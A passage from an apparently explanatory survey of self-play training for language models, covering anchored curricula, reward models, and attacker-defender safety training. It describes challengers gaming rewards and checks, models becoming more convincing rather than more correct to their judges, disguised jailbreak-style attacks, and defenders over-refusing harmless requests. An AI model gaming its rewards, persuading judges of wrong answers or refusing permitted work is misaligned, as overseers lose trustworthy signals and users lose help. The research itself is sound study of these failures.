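With the weak bonus, the challenger settled on a single hard combination of settings and the solver got worse as training continued. A strong bonus prevented this, but the solver did only about as well as with random settings. Adding curated puzzles made up nearly all of the remaining difference. On this reading, the loss of novelty lowered the solver's score by about ten points, and the loss of relevance lowered it by another seven. These estimates are rough, because the test had only 50 puzzles and no run combined curated puzzles with the weak bonus.

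*CompassPlay* reports a more direct comparison, using theorems that the Lean proof checker can verify. The challenger saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one. Its reward for relevance, called alignment, was high when learning the new proof would change the solver in the same direction as learning the original proof. Its reward for novelty was high when the two statements shared few tokens. The researchers compared the number of target theorems solved with the number under an ordinary difficulty reward:

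| Challenger's reward | Near-copies | Extra theorems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment only | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Both | 0% | +13.6 |

With alignment alone, the challenger mostly copied the original theorem, often just changing the names. With novelty alone, it stopped copying, but the solver proved fewer theorems than under the difficulty reward. The differences are small relative to the roughly 2,000 theorems solved in the better runs, and each method had only one run. Still, like the Countdown result, they suggest that a challenger needs both alignment and novelty.

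The 128 clusters in Mishra's experiment came from about 12,500 human-written mathematics problems. Rewarding coverage of those clusters makes questions more varied, but it also pulls them towards subjects that people had already chosen, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

A trainer could check whether an existing loop is losing novelty or relevance by comparing each round's tasks with the loop's earlier tasks and with real tasks from the target distribution. If new tasks increasingly need the same skills as earlier ones, the loop is losing novelty. If they remain unlike the earlier tasks but also become less like the real ones, it is losing relevance. Similarity scores are imperfect, so the trainer should also train separate copies of the same solver on early and late tasks, with verified answers and matched difficulty, and test the copies on the real tasks. If the late tasks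 improve performance less despite being just as varied, more novelty is unlikely to help.

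## The view that valid tasks lose relevance

On this view, loops drift because their rewards measure whether a task is valid and hard, and sometimes whether it is new, but not whether it resembles the work the model is for. A task can have a correct answer, suit the solver's current ability and differ from all the challenger's earlier tasks, yet teach nothing the trainer wanted. Most possible tasks don't resemble the intended work, so a challenger that can change its tasks in any direction, as long as the pass rate holds steady, will tend to move away from the target distribution, and its reward won't correct this.

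The remedy is to anchor the curriculum with information about the target. Researchers have taken this information from example tasks, a language model acting as judge, and outside documents.

### Bugs that differ only in their origin

The most direct evidence comes from code repair. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model both to plant bugs, as the challenger, and to fix them, as the solver. The challenger sees a programming problem with a correct solution and can edit the solution in any way. The result counts as a valid bug if the program still runs but fails at least one unit test (a small automatic check of what the program does). The solver then sees the problem, the faulty program and the test output, and makes four attempts at a fix. Each attempt that passes every test receives a reward of 1.

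The challenger's reward depends on $\rho$, the share of the four attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 0.25 \le \rho \le 0.75 \\ -0.2 & \text{if } \rho = 0 \text{ or } \rho = 1 \\ -1 & \text{if the bug is invalid} \end{cases}$$

If the solver gets four attempts at each bug, any valid bug it fixes one to three times falls inside the band, so all such bugs earn the same reward. The unit tests filter the data, but they can't show whether a programmer would ever make the mistake.

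To measure that, Choi and colleagues built a benchmark called BugSourceBench. It gives each Python problem four different faulty programs and keeps the instructions and tests the same. The main test set has 127 problems, and so 508 bugs, from these sources:

- **Human:** an annotator made one to four small edits to a correct solution, imitating common slips such as off-by-one errors.
- **Human-edited:** GPT-5 mini wrote an incorrect solution, and an annotator changed it further without correcting it.
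- **Qwen-7B:** a small coding model made the mistake while trying to solve the problem.
- **gpt-oss-20b:** a stronger model did the same.

One problem asks for a chart of the share of variance that a statistical method explains. The human-edited program plots the variance itself instead of the share, while both models' programs sum the data along the wrong axis. Only the source of the bug varies, so if a solver improves on bugs from one source and gets worse on bugs from another, a change of subject can't be the cause.

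Under ordinary self-play, later challengers wrote bugs that were harder for a fixed solver, and later solvers fixed more bugs from a fixed challenger. But the solver's benchmark score rose early in training and then fell, with the largest drop on the two kinds of bug that people helped create.

The final scores hide most of this decline, because Choi and colleagues used a separate set of problems to choose which saved version of each model to test:

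| Source of bug | No training | Solver only | Self-play | Anchored Self-Play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 58.3 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Human-edited | 30.8 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.8 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 36.1 |

In this table, ordinary self-play scores five points higher than the starting model on human bugs. The evidence for a later loss comes from the training curves, and perhaps from a separate comparison where ordinary self-play scored only 31.7% on human bugs and 20.9% on average. The paper doesn't explain why those scores are so much lower, but they could come from a version later in training. Giving the two roles separate weights didn't help in that comparison (28.5% on human bugs), so interference between the roles is probably not the cause.

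The human bugs are also less natural than their name suggests, because annotators planted them on request, whereas the two language models made theirs by accident. "Realistic" therefore partly means similar to what annotators thought a real mistake would look like.

### Two anchors from one reference set

Anchored Self-Play adds a reference set of 900 bugs, drawn equally from the four sources and separate from the test problems. It uses the set in two ways.

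The first is a similarity reward for the challenger. The trainer uses an embedding model to compare each edit (the difference between the correct program and the faulty one) with the reference edits, averages its similarity to the five closest and rescales the result to a score $s$ between 0 and 1. A valid bug $b$ then earns

$$r(b) = r_{\text{base}}(b) + 0.2\,\text{clip}\big(s(b) - B\big)$$

where $B$ is a running average of recent scores and "clip" limits the size of the bonus. Subtracting $B$ centres the reward, so that it depends on whether a bug is more realistic than the challenger's usual output. The raw scale of similarity scores would be a poor guide, since it varies between batches and embedding models.

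GRPO magnifies the small similarity bonus. Suppose the challenger writes four bugs for one problem, all in the difficulty band, with similarity scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. If $B$ is 0.6, their rewards are 0.98, 1, 1 and 1.02. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The similarity score breaks ties among bugs of acceptable difficulty, and ties are common because the difficulty reward is flat across the band.

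The second use is in training the solver. With some probability, the trainer replaces a generated bug with the reference bug for the same problem and updates only the solver. Updating the challenger on these bugs too, although it hadn't written them, lowered the average from 36.1% to 33.6%.

Together the two anchors beat ordinary self-play by 7.0 percentage points. Most of that gain came from the language models' own mistakes, where the improvements were 12.6 and 8.7 points. On human bugs the difference was 1.3 points, well within chance for 127 problems. However, the curves show that anchoring kept performance on human bugs more stable instead of letting it decline.

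Choi and colleagues also tested each anchor alone:

| Reference bugs in solver training | Similarity reward for challenger | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 29.1 |
| Yes | No | 29.5 |
| No | Yes | 30.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 36.1 |

The separate gains of 0.4 and 1.8 points add up to only 2.2, far less than the combined gain of 7.0. The paper's explanation is that the anchors address different problems, since one guides what the challenger writes and the other keeps giving the solver real bugs as the challenger changes. That is plausible, but an average over 508 bugs has a standard error of about 2 points, so only the combined result clearly differs from ordinary self-play.

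The reference bugs helped more as an anchor than as training data. The "solver only" run in the first table trained on the same bugs, along with bugs from a challenger that never changed, and gained only two points. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to bugs from the four sources left its average at about 21%, below where it started. Restricting the challenger to a fixed menu of small syntactic changes gave an average of about 23%.

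As few as 50 reference bugs improved on ordinary self-play, and larger sets helped further, mainly with the language models' mistakes. The contents of the set also mattered. With only human bugs as the reference set, the solver fixed 67.5% of human bugs but only 11.0% of those from gpt-oss-20b, slightly fewer than with no anchor. With only the language models' mistakes, it fixed 65.4% and 17.3%. The averages across all four sources are 32.0% with human bugs and 34.5% with the models' mistakes, though the paper's table seems to have the two swapped. A reference set is rarely a complete evaluation set in de Jong and Pollack's sense, and it can't be relied on to protect a skill that none of its examples exercise.

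Results on DebugBench, an outside benchmark, support the same conclusion. On 1,340 of its faulty Python programs, ordinary self-play scored 58.7% and the anchored version 60.3%. When Choi and colleagues trained and tested on separate parts of DebugBench, the anchored version reached 66.3%, while ordinary self-play stayed at 58.7%. The anchor helped far more when training matched the test, so a trainer who misjudges the target should expect a much smaller gain.

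### A handful of human questions

R-Few, the method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, applies a similar idea to general reasoning. The challenger writes each question after seeing zero to five human-written examples, chosen at random. It is free to explore when it has no examples, while several examples pull it towards the kind of question people ask. The solver trains on a mixture of generated and human questions of medium difficulty, with extra weight on the human ones.

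The human questions are a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. That is about 2,300 or 11,600 questions. These are the averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, with all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

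The larger R-Few model slightly outscored one trained on twenty times as much human data. Its lead comes entirely from a 7.5-point advantage on AMC, a mathematics competition. The two models are level on the other eight tests.

R-Few's questions also kept roughly their original length and variety, while R-Zero's grew longer. The choice of human examples affected the result, much as it did in code repair. When the human questions came from one subject, the solver usually improved most in that subject, though mathematics questions helped across more subjects.

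The cause of the gains is less clear. The ablations remove the challenger's training, its warm-up stage and the selection of questions by difficulty, but not the examples in the prompt or the human questions in the solver's training. The human questions also come with answers, while the loop labels its other questions by majority vote, so part of the benefit could come from better labels rather than more relevant tasks. The paper also describes a reward for similarity to the human questions, but its formula for the challenger's reward omits that term.

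### A judge that knows the target

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) start with 3,323 theorems they want solved, all written for the Lean proof checker. In every round, the solver makes eight attempts at each theorem. For each theorem the solver has never proved, the challenger sees the statement and writes an easier, related theorem as a stepping stone. The solver practises on both the original theorems and the easier ones.

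In a comparison run, the challenger earned rewards for difficulty alone, and its theorems became needlessly complex. After about four million proof attempts, it was producing many more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, but over 80% of them had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". Fewer than 10% of the target theorems have that form. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so adding parts is probably an easy way to complicate a theorem while keeping it provable. Lean accepted the proofs and the pass rates were suitable, but the extra practice didn't help the solver prove more of the targets.

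Self-Guided Self-Play adds a third role, the Guide, to prevent this. The Guide is a frozen copy of the starting model that reads the target and the new theorem and gives three ratings: relevance from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy, which is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions. The score is

$$R_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\big)$$

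except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes it zero. Some examples, all without redundant assumptions:

| Stepping stone | Relevance | Complexity | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very useful for the target, simple conclusion | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Directly useful, but a tangle of unrelated alternatives | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Possibly useful, simple conclusion | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Unrelated, simple conclusion | 1 | 0 | 4 |
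| The target with its variables renamed, simple conclusion | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The challenger's reward is this score multiplied by one minus the pass rate. The reward is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the round.

The name "self-guided" slightly overstates the model's independence, because the Guide applies a rubric that people wrote. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the challenger's theorems, and wrote the rubric to penalize the flaws they found.

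#### The scaling curves

Bailey and colleagues tracked the share of target theorems that the solver had proved at least once, and fitted this curve to it:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the number of answers the model has generated, $R_0$ is the starting share, and $A$ is the limit the share would approach with unlimited computation. The share is halfway between $R_0$ and $A$ when $C = C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how quickly it rises.

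The full method had a fitted limit of 67.1%, which is 7% higher than the limit for the best ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems. Self-play passed that lower limit in fewer than 80 rounds. Without the Guide, the fitted limit was 65.5%. Freezing the challenger did worse still, because the solver soon mastered everything the challenger wrote, but this version also beat ordinary reinforcement learning. A challenger that had no Guide and never saw the target theorems gave no improvement.

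Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the challenger a target. The 1.6 points attributed to the Guide are close to the uncertainty in the fit, since dropping the last 30% of the data lowered the full method's estimated limit by about as much. The Guide probably did help, because the version with it was ahead throughout training. But given how bad the theorems looked without the Guide, removing it hurt the solver surprisingly little over a run of this length.

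After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family given four attempts at each. The result is striking, but the comparison is uneven because the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at every theorem and learned from them. A better sign of progress is that self-play proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved in four million attempts, although self-play took eight million. These theorems also guided the training, so the experiment shows that an anchor can direct effort at a fixed list, but it is weaker evidence about mathematics beyond that list.

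Relevant tasks also can't restore a self-play loop that has disengaged. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a relative of GRPO, its answers became nearly uniform, so pass rates clustered at 0 and 1. The challenger received almost no reward, and training with self-play worked no better than CISPO alone.

Tool-R0 uses a lighter combination of the same ingredients. Acikgoz and colleagues give the challenger a short specification for each task, naming the subject area, the number of tools available and the number of calls required. The user sets how often each kind of task appears. The current solver then rates the task's coherence from 1 to 5. This needs no example data, but a specification such as "banking, four tools, two calls" doesn't describe what bank customers ask for. Because the judge is the current solver, it also changes during training, so its standards could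 drift along with the tasks. A frozen Guide avoids that but never learns which stepping stones worked. Bailey and colleagues expect this to become a limitation on harder problems, and suggest training the Guide on data about which theorems soon led to a proof of their target.

### Documents the solver doesn't see

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, argue that because two copies of one model know the same things, they have little new to ask each other about in self-play, and factual mistakes in their questions and answers build up unchecked. Their challenger therefore reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 web documents, half of them mathematical, and writes a question whose answer it takes from the passage. The solver must answer without seeing the passage. The challenger's reward is highest when half of the solver's attempts succeed.

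The paper compares questions that the challenger generated from one passage, about the sizes of the Sun and Moon, at different points in training. An early question was about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. A later one described a fictional planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse, gave the moon's size and distance and the star's size, and required the distance to the star. The answer, about 149.6 million kilometres, is still a number from the passage, but reaching it takes a calculation with ratios.

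SPICE beat the other methods on all four starting models, averaged over eleven tests:

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Larger, fixed challenger | SPICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

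The larger challenger was a 32-billion-parameter model that read the same documents but was not trained further. Although it was stronger, it was less useful than the small challenger, which adapted to the solver.

Liu and colleagues ran the loop on Qwen3-4B with and without the documents to isolate their effect. The model started at 35.8 and reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without. Self-play alone therefore added about five points, and the documents added another three. The gain from the documents is worthwhile, but it hardly supports the paper's broader claim that ungrounded loops inevitably plateau or collapse.

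The choice of documents steered what the solver learned:

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Mathematical only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that mixing the two gives the best overall score, 44.9 against 43.2 for mathematical documents alone. But the individual test scores for mathematical documents alone average about 45, not 43.2, so in this comparison the mixture seems to have improved one ability at the expense of the other without raising the overall score.

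#### Starting from the answer

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reverses the order for models that answer questions with a search engine. The challenger receives an answer, searches for facts that lead to it, and then writes a question. Given "Castle Drogo", it found that Edwin Lutyens had designed the castle and worked with Gertrude Jekyll on the garden at Hestercombe House. It then asked for the twentieth-century castle in Devon by the architect who created that garden with Jekyll. The solver must retrace the path with its own searches. The challenger's reward is one minus the solver's success rate.

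On its own, this reward would favour unanswerable questions. So before a question enters training, the solver must answer it correctly without searching, using only the documents the challenger found. Simple rules also reject questions that are very short, contain the answer, or came from a challenger that never searched.

An untrained 7-billion-parameter base model's average score across seven question-answering tests rose from 22.3 to 48.7. Much of that gain probably came from learning to use the search tool at all, since three models that already specialised in search gained only about two points each. For a version of the model that already followed instructions, training both the challenger and the solver gave 49.5, compared with 44.2 for training only the solver against a fixed challenger. In the solver-only run, the solver's reward rose to about 0.9 while its scores on two outside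 tests rose and then fell, so the pattern of drift appeared even with a fixed challenger.

Lu and colleagues describe the method as free of supervision, but the starting answers come from existing question-answering training sets. People chose those answers because they made for good questions, so they give the loop a rough guide to what is worth asking about. *SearchMaster* (2026) starts from unlabelled documents instead. It uses a frozen verifier to judge the answers, and estimates a question's difficulty from the number of different searches that successful attempts needed.

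### What each anchor costs and how a challenger could game it

| Method | What the trainer supplies | What it helps preserve | How a challenger could game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchored Self-Play | 50 to 900 real tasks | Resemblance to those tasks | Imitating features that the embedding model notices |
| R-Few | Thousands of questions with answers | Subject, style and some correct labels | Ignoring the examples |
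| Self-Guided Self-Play | A list of targets and a rubric | Relevance to the targets, clear statements | Writing tidy theorems that don't help |
| SPICE | A document collection | Breadth and factual grounding | Asking for obscure facts from the passage |
| Search self-play | A list of answers and a search engine | Answers with evidence behind them | Asking vague questions that its own documents happen to settle |

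The easiest anchor to set up depends on what the trainer already has, such as a log of past bugs to use as a reference set or a list of unsolved math problems to use as targets. Documents are the easiest to collect in bulk, but what people write about may be far from what users ask a model to do. Most of these methods rely on a test suite, a proof checker or a recorded answer to mark the solver's work, and anchors for values such as honesty would have to work without one.

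There is little evidence on which anchor works best. On the same nine tests, SPICE leads R-Few by 51.4 to 50.7 on the smaller Qwen3 model but trails by 55.4 to 56.7 on the larger one. The SPICE scores come from its own paper, so differences in training and testing could easily account for gaps of this size.

A model can learn to exploit any anchor that enters its reward. Embedding similarity is an obvious candidate, since R-Diverse found that embeddings can mistake a change of wording for a change of substance. A bug planter might learn edits that look like reference edits to the embedding model but that no programmer would make. When Choi and colleagues replaced their embedding model with an older one, CodeBERT, the average was almost the same, at 36.4%. They also grouped test problems by how closely the generated bugs resembled real ones, and the anchored solver did better than the ordinary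 one at every level of resemblance. The gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on one embedding model's quirks or on the similarity score alone. Neither test shows whether the late bugs would look real to programmers, but asking some would be a simple way to find out.

The Guide's rubric can also reward the challenger more for a hard, irrelevant theorem than for a moderately helpful one. An unrelated theorem with a simple conclusion scores 4 out of 8, and if the solver proves it one time in eight, the challenger earns 4 × 7/8 = 3.5. A possibly useful theorem that scores 6, and that the solver proves half the time, earns 6 × 1/2 = 3. Multiplying the other ratings by the relevance rating, instead of adding it to them, would fix this particular weakness. Bailey and colleagues report that the Guide's scores stayed high throughout training, but they would also have stayed high if the challenger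 had learned to exploit the Guide. Better evidence that the theorems stayed relevant is that they kept about the same length and form as the targets, and that the solver went on proving new ones.

With documents, the easy exploit is to copy a detail from the passage. Suppose a passage gives the year in which a village church was rebuilt, and the challenger offers four possible years, two of them absurd. The solver guesses between the other two and is right half the time, so the challenger gets its full reward for a question that involves no reasoning. Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing the challenger, in its prompt, to avoid single stated facts, to make each question understandable without the passage, and to explain how it made the question harder. The reward doesn't enforce these instructions, because a question counts as valid if the software can read it. Even the eclipse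 question has a shortcut, because its answer is the real distance from the Earth to the Sun and a solver could pick the familiar number.

Lu and colleagues caught their challenger exploiting the answerability check. Given the answer "Otis Williams", it asked only for a "Temptations singer". The Temptations have had many singers, but the documents it had found were mostly about Williams, so the solver could pass the check and then fail when it searched for itself. Their defence is to mix unrelated documents into the check. Average scores changed as follows:

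| Check | Single-fact questions | Questions needing several facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Challenger's documents only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With 1 unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| With 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

The check clearly matters, at least for single-fact questions. The benefit of unrelated documents is less certain, because the scores rise and fall with no clear pattern. Random documents might also miss the case that prompted their use. They could change the answer to a question such as "Who was born earliest?" by adding another biography, but they are unlikely to mention a second member of the Temptations. Documents about similar people or things would make a harder test.

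## Instruction following and safety, where no verifier exists

Trainers can't run a program to check whether an answer is helpful, honest or harmless, so most use another model to score it. The scorer may be a reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer, or a general language model with grading instructions. Unlike the rules of a Python interpreter, which stay the same as tasks and answers change, a model's scoring standard can shift. The trainer may update the scorer during training, or the answers may change until they reach cases that it judges badly.

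Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the second problem on school mathematics, where answers can be checked against a key hidden from the model. A 4-billion-parameter model answered questions without showing its reasoning, judged its own answers, and was trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. In a smaller sample, an unchanged copy of the judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers, up from 65%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. Even a panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

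Zhou suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was around 10 points instead of 74. Zhou also found that making the judge write its own answer before comparing cut its acceptance of wrong answers to about 1%. This method requires a question with one correct answer, so it doesn't carry over to requests for advice, which have many good answers.

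### Language Self-Play

Kuba and colleagues used a single 3-billion-parameter model as both challenger and solver. It acts as the challenger when given a special prompt and as the solver otherwise. The solver writes several answers to each query $q$, and a frozen reward model scores them. The challenger's reward is $-V(q)$, where $V(q)$ is the average score, so its reward is higher for queries that the solver answers badly.

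Both roles also pay a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, for a model $\pi$ that writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward, KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. In most training, the penalty limits how far a model can exploit errors in the reward. In this loop it also discourages the challenger from writing meaningless strings that no solver could answer well.

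LSP-Zero, the version with only these parts, sometimes degenerated. In one case, the solver answered most queries in Python. Adding a quality score from the frozen starting model steadied the training. That model gives each exchange up to seven points, two for a clear instruction and five for a reply that is understandable, relevant, complete, well written and in a style the user would like, but none specifically for whether the reply is true.

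With this score added, the challenger's reward is $V_Q(q) - V(q)$, where $V_Q(q)$ is the average quality score. The reward is highest when the quality scorer rates an exchange highly and the other scorer rates it poorly. This favours clear queries that are hard for the solver, as intended, but it would also favour queries on which the two scorers simply disagree.

On AlpacaEval, a set of about 800 instructions, GPT-4o compared each trained model's replies with the starting model's. A model compared with itself would win about a third of the time, because ties count separately. LSP-Zero won 40.1% and the full method 40.6%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing collection of instructions won 40.9%. These differences are well within what chance could produce, so self-play did about as well as training on the collection. When Kuba and colleagues started self-play from the model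 already trained on the collection, the full method raised its win rate to 43.1% and LSP-Zero lowered it slightly, to 40.0%.

The clearest gain in that second experiment was on conversational questions, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3% (from 23 to 37 of 80 questions). But the model got worse on Koala, a set of queries typical of real chatbot users. Kuba and colleagues attribute this to the challenger's tendency to write structured, orderly queries, which would make it a mild case of drift.

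Their sample queries suggest the same. After 500 iterations, the challenger generated a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to student projects. After 1,000, it generated a request for instructions for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using one 12-litre scuba tank. The solver produced a tidy design that put the pressure at that depth at about 1,000 times the surface pressure, when it is about 11 times. One example proves little, but a rubric about clarity and style could let this kind of answer through.

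The choice of reward model also mattered. With an older one, higher rewards didn't lead to better AlpacaEval results, and Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reward model's scores limits what the loop can achieve.

A competitive game may also be a poor fit for helpfulness, even with a perfect scorer. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5 through self-play to negotiate over books, hats and balls in a game whose rules determined the score. The model's average score with human partners rose from 4.6 to 11.6 when the players shared a total score, and from 0.8 to 4.9 when each played for itself. When one player's gain was the other's loss, the model learned to reach agreements with a copy of itself but routinely failed to reach them with people.

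### Attackers and defenders

Safety training has a more natural use for an opponent, since real users do try to get harmful answers. In Self-RedTeam, the method that *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes, one model plays both attacker and defender:

1. The attacker receives one of 26,000 existing requests, half of them harmful and half harmless but similar in form. It rewrites the request to disguise a harmful purpose or to make a harmless one look suspicious.
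2. The defender sees only the rewritten request and replies. Each side's reasoning is hidden from the other.
3. A separate classifier, WildGuard, decides whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. The defender earns reward for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite, plus a bonus if its rewrite keeps the original's harmful or harmless purpose.

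The harmless requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. The safety proof for this game assumes that a plain refusal always earns zero reward, so the defender has a safe reply to any prompt. The experiments use a more complicated reward.

Training against a changing defender produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse, as measured by sentence embeddings, than training against a fixed one. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics, the attacker trained against a fixed defender had used the same tactic 86.3% of the time, while no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play. This is evidence that co-evolution can prevent the repetition seen in other challengers, although the varied starting requests probably helped.

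The next table gives results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. "Imitation" means extra training on the starting model's own answers to ordinary requests. General quality is the win rate on a later version of AlpacaEval.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | General quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9 |
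| Defender only, fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0 |
| Defender only, with imitation | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with imitation | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1 |

Self-play made the model much safer than training on fixed attacks did. It also made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests, though far fewer than some other methods did. On another test, the LLM-LAT method cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's compliance with harmless requests from 92.4% to 0.4%, while compliance was about 95% with Self-RedTeam.

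General quality fell by nearly half when models trained on the safety game without imitation. Adding imitation restored general quality but reduced the safety gain by about 10 points. Even with imitation, the Llama model's general quality fell from 24.7 to 21.4.

The researchers also checked whether the model had merely learned to satisfy WildGuard. Attack success still fell when other models judged the responses, and a defender trained with a different classifier also did well under WildGuard. This is reassuring, but Zhou found that judges from different families can share a blind spot. The defender was also far from secure, since an attacker that planned over several turns succeeded 66% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76%.

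### Rubrics written from documents

*SCOPE* applies self-play to open-ended work such as research reports and plans. The challenger writes a task from a Wikipedia article. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the article and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The solver sees neither the article nor the rubric, so it has to search for information. The frozen model grades the answer by the share of criteria met. The challenger's reward is highest when the average grade is one half.

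After three rounds, the average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks were as follows, with training on about 9,000 curated prompts for comparison:

| Model | Before training | Curated prompts | Self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

Gains averaged about 11 points on research tasks but only 3 on everyday user assistance, where a Wikipedia article is a less useful guide to what people want.

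The rubrics alone didn't keep the loop stable. The grader tended to favour long answers, so the trainers penalised length. When they removed this penalty, Qwen3-8B's score fell to 32.8 in the third round, below its starting level. When they instead removed the checks that tied tasks to their documents, the score fell to 37.4. Both versions had stayed close to the full method for the first two rounds, so a shorter experiment would not have revealed the problem.

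Writing the rubrics was harder than applying them. Increasing the grader's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the final average by only 0.7 points, but having a 4-billion-parameter model write the rubrics lowered it by 2.8 points. Its rubrics often left out facts from the article, so almost any answer on the topic could satisfy them.

### When the judge learns too

A frozen scorer can't adapt to new kinds of answer. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the evaluator along with the attacker and defender, updating one at a time. The evaluator's training labels come from votes among several other models. It classifies each reply, and the defender receives −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe reply that offers useful guidance. Self-RedTeam, by contrast, penalises any failure to refuse a harmful request. Both rules are reasonable, but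 they define a good reply differently, and self-play provides no way to choose between them.

JailbreakBench attacks on the 14-billion-parameter defender succeeded 4.6% of the time, down from 31.5%, and its scores on reasoning tests barely changed. The evaluators also improved, but the 8-billion-parameter one reached only 64.3% accuracy on the three groups, up from 54.9%, while the 14-billion-parameter one started at 97.0%. The paper doesn't explain this large gap.

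Tan and colleagues don't compare their trained evaluator with a frozen one, so it is unclear whether the training helped. They also don't report how often the defender refuses harmless requests. They do warn that a closed loop could amplify the evaluator's errors.

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) shows how that could happen in a toy model. The only possible outputs are the 4,096 sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight. A small network, the policy, learns to produce sequences that a second small network, the judge, scores highly. The judge learns in turn from the policy's output. Each sequence has a fixed true quality that is hidden from the judge. Because there are so few sequences, Sarr could calculate the true quality exactly.

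Real quality rose in the first round and then almost stopped, while the judge's scores kept rising. The policy soon produced nearly the same sequence every time, and the judge's agreement with the truth fell. Sarr then tried several interventions, reporting the best setting of each:

| Condition | Real quality | Judge's rank correlation with the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge and policy both learn | 1.59 | 0.45 |
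| Frozen judge | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Judge learns a tenth as often | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Same, plus corrections from a few true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Several judges averaged | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Judge reset at intervals | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Continuous correction from true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

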